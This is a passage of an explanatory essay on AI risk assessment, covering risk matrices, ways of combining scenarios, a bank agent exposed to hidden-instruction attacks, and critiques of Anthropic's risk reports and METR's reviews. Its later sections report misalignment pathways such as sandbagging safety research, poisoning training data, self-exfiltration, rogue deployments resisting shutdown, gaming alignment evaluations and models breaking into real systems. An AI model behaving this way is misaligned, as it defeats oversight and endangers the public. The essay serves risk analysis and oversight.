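One set of questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could read the answers almost directly off the new labels. Without those questions, the effect of the labels was still 0.34. The new labels made people very slightly worse at simple tasks, such as reading off a risk's level, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar.

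The labels mattered much more than the grid. People who read a paragraph with the 1-to-625 labels and a separate key averaged 10.91, while people who saw a standard matrix labelled 1 to 5 with the same kind of key averaged 7.60. Sutherland and colleagues tested the general public with one or two risks at a time, so a matrix might help more when a reader compares thirty. Few participants had used risk matrices before, so the results for professionals could differ.

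The workbook numbers its severity levels from 1 to 6, and people did badly with labels of this kind. The axis could easily show "40,000 deaths or more" and "3.5 million deaths or more" instead of 4 and 5, but that probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because people got over 40% of the comparisons wrong even with the better labels.

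## Combining several scenarios into one overall level

A board deciding whether to release an AI system wants to know how dangerous the system is overall, which a list of fifty rated scenarios doesn't show. The European code of practice also requires an overall judgement, but leaves the method to the provider.

Suppose the bank's assessor has found ten ways in which the customer-service agent could cost customers $500 million within a year. Hidden instructions could make it leak account details, a faulty update could make it pay refunds to the wrong people, and so on. Each has a 0.5% chance, and they are independent. In the workbook, each therefore has severity 2, likelihood 6 and risk level 4. But the chance of at least one of them happening is

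$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{10} \approx 4.9\%$$

which is likelihood 7, and with severity 2 the risk level is 5. None of the ten scenarios reaches that level alone. Three of them together would be enough, with a chance of about 1.5%.

The table applies five possible rules to three lists of scenarios. The third list adds ninety trivial scenarios. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million loss, and the workbook rates each at level 0.

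| Rule | One scenario | Ten scenarios | Ten scenarios and ninety trivial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest level** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average level** | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| **Count per level** | One at 4 | Ten at 4 | Ten at 4, ninety at 0 |
| **Sum of expected harm** | $2.5 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| **Chance of at least one $500 million loss** | 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The highest level is the same for all three lists, so the rule doesn't show a tenfold difference in risk. The level would also stay the same if the bank removed nine of the ten scenarios, although this would cut the expected loss by 90%. The rule works well when one scenario is much worse than the rest. Each workbook level represents roughly twenty times the expected deaths of the one below, so two or three scenarios at level 5 add little to one at level 6, but twenty would roughly double the risk.

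The average is worse because adding trivial scenarios lowers it. A careful assessor who records every minor fault would report a lower risk for the same system than one who stops after the first ten scenarios.

### Counts and totals

Counting the scenarios at each risk level shows how many there are and how bad each one is, but often not which of two systems is more dangerous. For example, the counts alone don't show whether a system with one scenario at level 7 is more dangerous than a system with thirty at level 6.

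IEC 31010, which IEC and ISO publish jointly, is the main international guide to risk assessment techniques (IEC, 2019). It states that qualitative and semi-quantitative measures of risk "cannot be directly aggregated". For example, it lists as a limitation of risk matrices that nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws on the guide for techniques that might suit advanced AI.

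That is slightly too strict for a scale with numerical ranges, because an assessor can add up the lower ends and the upper ends of the ranges. A scenario with severity 2 and likelihood 6 on the workbook's scales has between 0.02 and 7 expected deaths, or the equivalent in money, so ten of them have between 0.2 and 70. If the assessor knew only that all ten were at level 4, the range would be 0.1 to 3,500. A count for each cell of the matrix is therefore much more informative than a count for each level, but even in the narrower range the upper end is 350 times the lower end.

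With fully numerical estimates, the assessor can add up the expected harm. IEC 31010 allows this in principle if all the harms share a unit, but warns that simply adding risks up is not a reliable basis for decisions and that ignoring correlations can be grossly misleading. The warning needs some qualification, because expected harms add up correctly whether or not the scenarios are connected:

$$E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y)$$

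The connections between the scenarios change how the losses are spread. If the bank's ten scenarios are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.1%. If they always happen together, the bank has a 0.5% chance of a $5 billion loss and a 99.5% chance of no loss. The expected loss is $25 million either way, but a bank that could afford to compensate its customers for one $500 million loss might not survive ten at once.

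The standard gives a related example of 1,000 people living below a dam. If each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a collapse, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year. The expected number would be the same for 1,000 people in different towns who faced unconnected dangers of that size, but a dam collapse could wipe out a whole community.

The standard suggests using Monte Carlo simulation to keep this information. A computer simulates many thousands of possible years, including the connections between scenarios, and records the total loss in each. The results show how often the loss exceeds any given amount. If the assessor has no numbers, the standard lets experts form an overall judgement from the detailed information, provided they state their assumptions.

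### When nobody knows how the scenarios are connected

The chance of at least one scenario is easier to explain to a board than a simulation, but it makes sense only for a stated amount of harm, such as a loss of $500 million or more. Otherwise a trivial loss counts as much as a ruinous one. It also depends on the connections between scenarios, which assessors rarely know. They can still put limits on it. For two scenarios,

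$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

The last term can't be negative, so the total is at most the sum of the two probabilities. Nor can it exceed the smaller of the two, because both scenarios can't happen more often than the rarer one does. The total is therefore at least the larger probability. The same reasoning extends to any number of scenarios:

$$\max\{p_1, \dots, p_n\} \le P(\text{at least one}) \le \min\{1,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n\}$$

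For the bank, the chance that at least one of the ten scenarios happens ranges from 0.5%, if they always happen together, to 5%, if no two ever do. If the scenarios are independent, it is 4.9%, close to the upper limit because unlikely events seldom coincide. When the probabilities are small, an assessor can add them up and will overestimate only slightly unless the scenarios are strongly connected.

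For scenarios of equal severity, the highest-level rule keeps only the highest likelihood, which is the lower limit. This is correct if the scenarios always happen together and an underestimate otherwise.

The upper limit is useful for setting targets. If the board will accept a 1% chance of a $500 million loss and the assessor has ten scenarios, holding each to 0.1% keeps the total chance within 1%, however the scenarios are connected. IEC 31010 similarly advises anyone setting the acceptable likelihood of a single severe risk to remember that other risks can lead to the same harm. Matrices usually don't account for this. The Ministry of Defence notes that they are used to assess safety issues one at a time and so don't help anyone understand the total risk.

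The same problem arises across companies. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford AI governance group, points out that the public is accepting risk from all AI developers together, while most discussion concerns each company's own process. Suppose ten developers each keep the yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to 1%, and each reports that figure. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe could be as high as 10% a year. Over a decade, it would be 63% if the risks are independent across companies and years.

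### Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance

In the Delphi study, 18 AI risks had at least a 10% average chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. It is tempting to combine these into the chance of any catastrophe at all. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the result would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

If 18 risks with a 10% chance each always happened together, the chance of at least one happening would be 10%. The experts' average estimate for dangerous capabilities was higher, at 21.5%, which becomes the lower limit. The upper limit is 100%, because 18 chances of 10% add up to 180%. These limits are approximate, because they strictly apply to the beliefs of one person or one fixed group, and a different group of experts rated each risk.

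Treating the risks as independent is a poor assumption here, because one event can count under several of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the developer had released the system early to beat a rival, the same attack could also count under a third risk, "competitive dynamics". If the 18 risks were really six separate dangers, each described in three ways, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 47% instead of 85%.

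So it would be a mistake to quote the 85% as the experts' forecast. The simplest way to get such a forecast is to ask each expert for the chance of an AI catastrophe from any cause by 2030.

### Splitting one scenario into ten

The headline figure of 18 risks out of 24 also depends on how the researchers divided the categories. According to MIT's summary, most established frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, is well above that threshold. If the researchers had split it into three equal parts that didn't overlap, each would have had a chance of about 7%, below the threshold.

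The bank can do the same thing with its matrix. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an outsider tricks the agent into a leak that costs customers $500 million. This scenario has severity 2 and likelihood 7, so its risk level is 5. The assessor then replaces it with ten scenarios, one for each way the outsider could send the hidden instructions, such as a complaint form, an email or a scanned letter. Each has a 0.5% chance and a risk level of 4, so the highest level falls from 5 to 4 even though the agent is as dangerous as before. With a hundred narrower scenarios at 0.05% each, the highest level would fall to 3.

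Splitting the harm has the same effect. If the leak would cost ten groups of customers $50 million each, the assessor could write one scenario for each group. Each scenario still has a likelihood of 5%, but its severity drops to 1, so its risk level is again 4.

The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting". A company could do it deliberately to avoid a threshold, but it also happens when assessors are being thorough. IEC 31010 notes that more detailed work produces more scenarios, each with a lower likelihood. The workbook for probabilistic risk assessment offers several depths of assessment, from a quick look at groups of features to a study of each feature and its interactions. A deeper assessment may raise the highest level by finding dangers that the quick one missed, or lower it by dividing up dangers that the quick one had already found. Each report carries a code showing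 its depth, so readers can at least avoid comparing a shallow assessment with a deep one.

The standard's remedy is to decide how to group scenarios before rating any of them, and then to group them consistently. For the bank, the rule might be to count every route to a leak by an outsider as one scenario in the matrix. The assessor can still analyse the routes separately, because a safeguard may block some and not others, and then add their probabilities before looking up the level. Splitting a scenario doesn't change the total, since ten parts at 0.5% still add up to the original 5%, as long as the parts don't overlap.

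### The workbook's report card

Wisakanto and colleagues argue against reducing an assessment to a single figure for the whole system. They think a single figure hides how different risks would affect society and how the risks interact. A system that might help cause a pandemic and one that might undermine elections could both score 6, although different people would have to deal with each risk.

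The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues produces a single overall risk level alongside more detailed results. Its report card gives the highest level for each group of the system's features, with separate columns for simple scenarios and for those that involve interactions or knock-on effects. It then gives the highest level overall. They use the highest level because an average would dilute the most dangerous scenarios. This is consistent with IEC 31010 because it involves no arithmetic on the levels. But the overall level describes only the worst scenario, not the combined risk from all of them.

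The workbook also sorts scenarios by the part of society they would damage. The six default categories are social ties, the economy, critical infrastructure, government, the environment and public health. Whoever commissions the assessment can replace these with other categories, such as those in a regulation. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assigning scenarios to categories relies heavily on the assessor's judgement, and they want more objective criteria. The results appear in a table and a radar chart with one axis per category. The area of the shape on the chart is not a meaningful measure, because it depends on the order of the axes.

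The card comes with a tallied risk matrix and an output log that lists every scenario with the reasons for its ratings. PRA for AI tells readers to always use both alongside the card. For the bank's agent, the card would show a 4 whether the assessor had found one scenario or ten. With ten, the tallied matrix would show a 10 in the cell for severity 2 and likelihood 6, so a reader could infer that the combined likelihood might be a level higher.

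The highest-level rule can also make the result too high, as keeping the highest of several assessors' ratings does. If each of the bank's ten scenarios independently has a 10% chance of being rated one level too high, the overall level has a 65% chance of being above the correct highest level. The rule also doesn't add up scenarios, which pushes the result lower, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

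Releasing a system is still a yes-or-no decision, so somebody has to weigh all the risks together. The bank could give its board the highest risk level and the chance of at least one loss above a stated amount, with upper and lower limits for that chance. This adds one line to the report and would have shown the board the difference between one scenario and ten.

### One safeguard for many scenarios

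Suppose instead that all ten of the bank's scenarios are attacks, and that the bank relies on one filter for hidden instructions to stop them. While the filter works, each attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding within the year. If the filter fails, each has a 10% chance. The bank puts the chance of the filter failing at 4%, and for simplicity a failure lasts all year. The likelihood of each scenario is then

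$$0.96 \times 0.1\% + 0.04 \times 10\% \approx 0.5\%$$

just as before. The assessor would give the ten scenarios the same ratings as ten independent ones, but they behave differently as a group:

| | Independent scenarios | Scenarios that share a filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of each scenario** | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Chance of at least one** | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| **Chance of two or more** | 0.1% | 1.1% |
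| **Expected loss** | $25 million | $25 million |

Sharing a filter makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but about ten times as likely that several things go wrong in the same year. If the filter fails, the chance of at least one successful attack is 65%.

The matrix also doesn't show the value of improving the filter. If the bank halves the chance of failure to 2%, the likelihood of each scenario falls to 0.3% and the expected loss falls from $25 million to $15 million. But 0.3% is still likelihood 6, so all ten scenarios stay at level 4. Neither the report card nor the tallied matrix would change, although improving the filter might be the best use of the bank's money.

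IEC 31010 tells assessors to look for failures with a common cause, and to consider building a model of causes where the links between risks are significant. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for this, which are diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. In the bank's network, the filter would appear once, with arrows leading to all ten attacks, so changing its failure rate would change every result that depends on it. The bank may have to guess the probabilities the network needs. A simpler step is to count how many scenarios in the workbook's log depend on each safeguard working. If ten scenarios depend on the same filter, the assessor should also rate the case in which it fails.

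Scenarios can also share assumptions. If an assessor rates twenty scenarios as unlikely because tests suggested that the model can't plan an attack, and the tests were wrong, all twenty likelihood ratings are too low. Listing more scenarios doesn't protect against this mistake.

Many organisations may also depend on the same model. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a bias in medical diagnosis that spreads as more healthcare providers adopt similar models, until the same group of patients gets worse care almost everywhere. Patients can normally get a second opinion at another hospital, but here that hospital's system would make the same mistake. An assessment of only one hospital would miss this. Wisakanto and colleagues consider better modelling of failures that affect several AI systems at once to be one of the most important needs for future research.

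### Scenarios that nobody listed

All five rules cover only the scenarios on the list. Caputo and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to map every harmful scenario for a general-purpose AI system, and suggest starting with a core set of representative ones. This is sensible, but each representative scenario then has to stand for all the similar ones. If the assessor analyses the complaint form as an example of ten possible routes for hidden instructions, the likelihood rating should cover all ten. Rating only the complaint form would have the same effect as splitting the scenario into ten and leaving out nine.

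Some dangers don't belong to any family that anyone has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for them. The assessor can make this margin explicit by adding an entry to the list, "Something not listed here costs customers at least $500 million within a year," and giving it a probability. If the assessor thinks the ten listed scenarios account for about half the danger, the entry gets 5%, and the chance of at least one such loss rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. If the assessor thinks they account for only a fifth, the entry gets about 20%, and the chance rises to 24%.

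These are guesses, but leaving the entry out amounts to assuming zero. Two teams can improve the guess by listing scenarios independently. Suppose the first finds 20 scenarios, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, which suggests that it finds about half of all scenarios. Its 15 would then be half of about 30. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

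The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Similar teams will find and miss many of the same scenarios, so the estimate will usually be too low. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the missing scenarios are, and the strangest ones may be the most severe.

IEC 31010 notes that assessors can't identify some risks in advance, and calls for a way to record new ones and recognise early warnings. The bank's assessor should therefore check each incident or near miss against the list. If three of the first four incidents weren't on it, the assessor should raise the probability of the entry for unlisted scenarios, even if all three were harmless.

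## Reporting an overall level: Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

In 2026 Anthropic began publishing an overall level for each of several catastrophic risks from all its models together, including those that only its own staff use. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from AI. The report's summary table gives each risk a level in a few words, a format the European code also allows.

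Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August came out on August 14, and its levels describe the models Anthropic had on July 15, the report's coverage date. The February report concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. By July, Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, which it has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date, so the August levels don't apply to it.

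| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment in high-stakes settings:** a model abuses its access inside a powerful organisation | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| **Automated research:** AI speeds up a technical field so much that it upsets the balance of power or people lose control | Very low | Low |
| **Known chemical and biological weapons:** AI helps individuals or small groups obtain them | Very low but not negligible | Higher, but not above low |
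| **New chemical and biological weapons:** AI helps better-resourced groups create them | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No rise reported |

The August entries for weapons follow *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written for security specialists. The post reports only two increases, for misalignment and known weapons, and wrongly says that automated research stayed at "low", when its February level was "very low". The mistake is understandable because Anthropic wrote directly below the February table that risks were "low" for every threat, using "low" both as the name of one level and loosely for anything up to that level.

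The change for known weapons followed the discovery of a gap in the safeguards. Filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were off for 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report lists these filters among the protections on which it bases its risk level.

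### Eight pathways and what they leave out

For misalignment, the August report shows how Anthropic got from many dangers to one word. The company starts with eight pathways, or ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a disaster:

1. It does less than its best on safety research.
2. It undermines a particular piece of safety research.
3. It leaves hidden flaws in code that later misaligned models could use.
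4. It poisons the data that will train later models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and runs there.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
7. It undermines research at other AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The total also has to include harm by any other route, and harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. In symbols,

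$$R = R_{\text{pathways}} + R_{\text{other routes}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

Anthropic then splits the first term into three kinds of misalignment. "Known" misalignment is any that the company has reason to think exists. "Pervasive" misalignment is unknown, severe and active across a broad range of inputs. "Context-dependent" misalignment is also unknown and severe, but appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, goes through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Each kind of misalignment contributes a product of three factors:

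$$R_i = P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. These are Anthropic's claims about the nine factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known** | High, since examples exist | Low | Low ("likely to be mitigated") |
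| **Pervasive** | "Very unlikely" | No separate claim | Somewhat low ("somewhat likely to be mitigated") |
| **Context-dependent** | Low when combined with the harm | Low when combined with the probability | Low ("likely to be mitigated") |

None of these claims includes a number, but an assessor can still reason about products in words, up to a point. If the assessor measures harm as a fraction of a full catastrophe, every factor is between 0 and 1, so the product can't exceed the smallest factor. Known misalignment is common, but its low expected harm therefore keeps its term low.

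The pervasive term depends almost entirely on the words "very unlikely". In American intelligence reports, that phrase means a 5–20% chance. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 5% chance of existing and leads to a catastrophe unless safeguards prevent it, and the safeguards fail 40% of the time. The term would then be a 2% chance of catastrophe. Anthropic presumably means something far smaller, but the phrase doesn't show how much smaller.

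Most of the table also depends on an assumption that is not listed as a factor. Anthropic considers its models "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that would reveal misalignment. Finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none only if models lack this ability. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models had it. An error in this assumption would therefore make several factors too low at once.

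Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems only when it searched about 141,000 old test transcripts. These cases weaken any argument that Anthropic would have seen a problem if there were one, though they don't show that the models can hide what they do, because Anthropic had not looked closely enough.

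The claim that eight pathways are enough is harder to test. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but objects that Anthropic chose these dangers and then prepared for them. Good defences against these eight are weak evidence about the risk from a danger Anthropic did not expect.

### What "low" measures

Anthropic defines the total as an expected harm, the catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent, weighted by probability. But "low" is an odd description of an expected harm when the harm is so large. In February, Anthropic used "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. In the workbook's table, a global catastrophe has a risk level of at least 6 out of 9 unless its probability is below one in 100 million, and nobody has evidence good enough to support a figure that small for a new AI model.

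"Low" makes more sense as a likelihood. If the size of the harm is fixed in advance, expected harm depends only on its probability, and "low" means that the catastrophe is improbable. The security blog post describes the August changes as threats that "moved up in severity". This is mistaken, because Anthropic judged severity when it selected the threats, and the level mainly reflects how likely they are.

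Even read as a likelihood, the word leaves open which event it refers to. Most of the eight pathways would do their damage indirectly, by making a later disaster more likely. Anthropic gives priority to cases that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by 50% or more in proportion. Suppose that the probability is 10% to begin with, so that serious sabotage would raise it to 15%, and that there is a 1% chance of such sabotage. The added chance of catastrophe is

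$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.0005$$

or one in 2,000. Someone who thinks that the initial probability is only 1% would get one in 20,000. These two people agree completely about the model and its safeguards, and differ by a factor of ten because they disagree about the future in general. "Low" could refer to the 1%, to the one in 2,000 or to the one in 20,000.

Anthropic also assesses each risk in two ways. The "marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. A company could have a very low marginal risk in a very dangerous industry, but the February summary table gives one level per threat and doesn't label it as marginal or absolute.

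This matters because the level informs a decision. In February, Anthropic cited the low risks as a reason for concluding that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The benefits of a new model might justify a one-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe but not a one-in-2,000 chance, so readers need to know roughly which one Anthropic had in mind to check that conclusion.

### From "very low" to "low"

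The wording for misalignment has changed twice since the 2025 pilot, the first time without a change of level:

| Report | Main models | Level |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot, 2025** | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| **February 2026** | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| **April 2026** | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| **August 2026** | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal model | Low |

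The April entry comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers a single model. Anthropic rated separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. The risk rose between February and April but stayed "very low". A table of the levels alone would not show the increase, so the company described it in words.

The text around a risk level can also change while the level stays the same. On April 7, Anthropic wrote that it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. Three days later, it replaced this with a narrower statement about improving on the kinds of misalignment it had already found in Mythos Preview. A changelog at the front of the report records the edit.

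The threat being rated also changed. In February it included innocent mistakes that a model makes in high-stakes situations. By April, Anthropic had excluded "honest mistakes", and the August report also excludes them. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves out too much, because he regards most of the harm in OpenAI's incidents that summer as incidental to what its agents were trying to do. Over the same period, Anthropic replaced "catastrophic outcomes" in its description of the threat with "significantly harmful outcomes", which sounds broader. The February and August levels therefore apply to slightly different dangers, and it isn't clear which change had the greater effect.

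Anthropic attributed the August rise to increased uncertainty. Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz's restatement of the argument, the individual claims still imply that the risk through the eight pathways is very low, but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution.

Anthropic may not have needed this reason. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk is a sum that includes this one, so it must be at least "low" even if the other terms are negligible. Mowshowitz makes the same point. He also agrees with the higher level because of uncertainty, and would have chosen it even if he had accepted all the other claims and the engineered risk had been very low.

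### Should uncertainty raise the level?

There is a good mathematical argument that it should. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if Anthropic is right about covert capabilities and 2% if it is wrong. An assessor who is 95% sure that it is right gets

$$0.95 \times 0.01\% + 0.05 \times 2\% \approx 0.11\%$$

More than 90% of this estimate comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If surprising incidents reduce the assessor's confidence in the argument to 85%, the estimated chance of catastrophe nearly triples to about 0.31%, even though the argument is the same and nobody has found a dangerous model.

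Uncertainty about a small probability is usually a reason to raise the risk level, because the true probability can be much further above the estimate than below it. An assessor who is certain that a risk is 0.1% and one who thinks it equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% might both describe it as "around one in a thousand", but the second assessor's average is about 0.5%, five times as high. If the second assessor thought 0.05% and 0.15% equally likely instead, the average would still be 0.1%. So uncertainty is a reason to raise the level when it includes the possibility of a much larger risk, as Anthropic's does.

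The main objection to a one-word risk level is that it can't show why it changed. The level may rise because the model has become more dangerous or because the company has become less sure of the risk. In either case the company should restrict the model or improve its safeguards, but in the second it should also run better tests. The February entry for new weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", states the risk level and the uncertainty separately.

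The treatment of uncertainty also affects companies' incentives. If uncertainty never raised risk levels, a company could keep its levels low by not looking for problems. But when uncertainty always raises the level, a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds may look more dangerous than a rival that never searched. The first incentive seems worse because it rewards ignorance about catastrophic risks. Readers can reduce the second by not comparing levels between companies that put very different amounts of effort into looking for problems.

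The same word can also hide changes that point in opposite directions. Suppose a company's next model strays outside its permitted area far less often in tests, but suspects more often that it is being tested. The first change suggests less risk, but the second adds uncertainty because it makes the tests a weaker guide to real use. If the company again reports "low", readers can't tell whether the two changes cancelled out or the level covers too wide a range for either to affect the rating.

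### METR on automated research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, it published its review of the February report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the risk was "very low" but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests for this kind of work, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. One question was whether Opus 4.6 was likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic argued that a model that couldn't easily do this job was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe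 by automating research.

METR criticised both the survey and the argument. It considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and it had found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the other 15 people all answered "no" and were a random sample, up to 18% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The survey also measures what staff believe about the model, which is only indirect evidence of what the model can do.

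The argument is also incomplete, because AI could greatly accelerate research before it can replace a researcher. Suppose a model does 80% of the work on a project almost instantly and people do the remaining 20% at their usual speed. The project then takes about a fifth of the time, even though the model couldn't do any one person's whole job.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with "very low" if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Its agreement therefore provides little support for Anthropic's method.

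The updated review assumes that Anthropic will revise its report to make the missing answer clear. That would correct the count but not answer the larger criticisms. METR had also recommended reporting other kinds of evidence, and the August report includes some. According to Mowshowitz, it has a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which the internal model scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%.

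METR reviewed the new section on automated research in November, with much more access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a capability threshold and a risk level measure different things. A company may have to act when a model crosses a threshold, even if the present risk is low. Reporting only the risk level would therefore leave out the threshold question, on which METR and Anthropic may disagree.

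### How METR words its own conclusions

METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, in a pilot that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is about "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one, and did not choose a risk level. It concluded that the agents "plausibly" had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make these highly robust against shutdown attempts.

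This is consistent with Anthropic's "very low" from the same months, although it sounds more alarming. Starting a small rogue deployment is only an early step on one of Anthropic's eight pathways. A catastrophe would also require the deployment to survive, gain influence and do enormous damage.

METR's wording has the advantage of describing an event. Engineers can investigate whether an agent has the means to start a rogue deployment, and if it doesn't, they know which part of the conclusion to change. The wording also shows what to watch for next, and METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months. A bare "low" gives little indication of what would prove it wrong. Cotra (2026) similarly complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardized claims that others can verify.

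But "plausibly" has no numerical range either, and the capacity to do something is different from the probability of doing it. A bank clerk may have the means, motive and opportunity to steal, but most clerks never do. METR's conclusion doesn't include a rating for the probability of a rogue deployment or the harm from one, so it can't be placed in a matrix or compared with the risk from a biological weapon. It also describes four companies at once, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide which company to inspect first.

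### What belongs beside the word

A risk level needs a definition that doesn't depend on other vague words. In the 2025 pilot, "very low but not negligible" meant that the models did "not pose a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes, as quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Two readers who disagree about "low" will probably also disagree about "significant". A usable definition would name the event, specify whether honest mistakes count, and separate the company's contribution from the industry's total.

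The overall level also needs a time period, because a coverage date fixes which models the level describes but not how long the harm has to appear. A hidden flaw that a model leaves in code this year might cause damage in 2030. A numerical range would show how wide the level is, and printing the previous range next to it would reveal changes like the one in April.

Dissent is useful because a single level can hide disagreement within a group. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the review raises the concern that Anthropic's models may have learned to do well on the alignment assessment in particular. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this criticism, but the reviewer is one of its own models. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to request outside reviews of the risk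 reports, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust didn't request one for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway.

Readers also need to know what the company could remove, both from its own report and from the reviewer's. The terms have differed a great deal:

| METR's publication | What METR used | What companies could do |
|---|---|---|
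| **Frontier Risk Report** | Internal models and private information from the companies | Redact private information, or withdraw silently before approving its release |
| **Review of the August misalignment section** | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redact any part or veto publication |
| **Review of the August research section** | The internal version and extensive other private data | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that this had happened |

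Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give the terms for the misalignment review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and report that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed before publication. Without that statement, a reader would have to wonder whether a veto had affected the review, since a veto can influence a reviewer even if nobody uses it. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. The most useful disclosure is in the research review, where METR could say whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had removed.

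All this fits in a short paragraph. With invented numbers and reviewers, an entry for misalignment might read:

> We rate the risk **low**. We estimate a 0.05–1% chance that misalignment in the models we had on July 15 causes or contributes to a global catastrophe by the end of 2030. The estimate covers only our own models and excludes honest mistakes. Our range in February was 0.01–0.3%. Most of the increase comes from doubt about our tests, not from new evidence of dangerous behaviour. Two of our nine assessors preferred "moderate", and their reasons are in an appendix. We removed some security details from the public version. An outside reviewer read them and found that they don't affect the level.

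## Estimating risk in numbers instead of levels

An assessor who wants to report a range, such as a 0.05–1% chance of catastrophe, can state how uncertain they are about each quantity in a scenario and have a computer combine the answers. The bank's assessor, for example, doesn't know how many outsiders will try to plant hidden instructions in a year, how often an attempt will work, or how much a successful one will cost. For each quantity, the assessor gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value:

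| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts in a year** | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **Chance that an attempt works** | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
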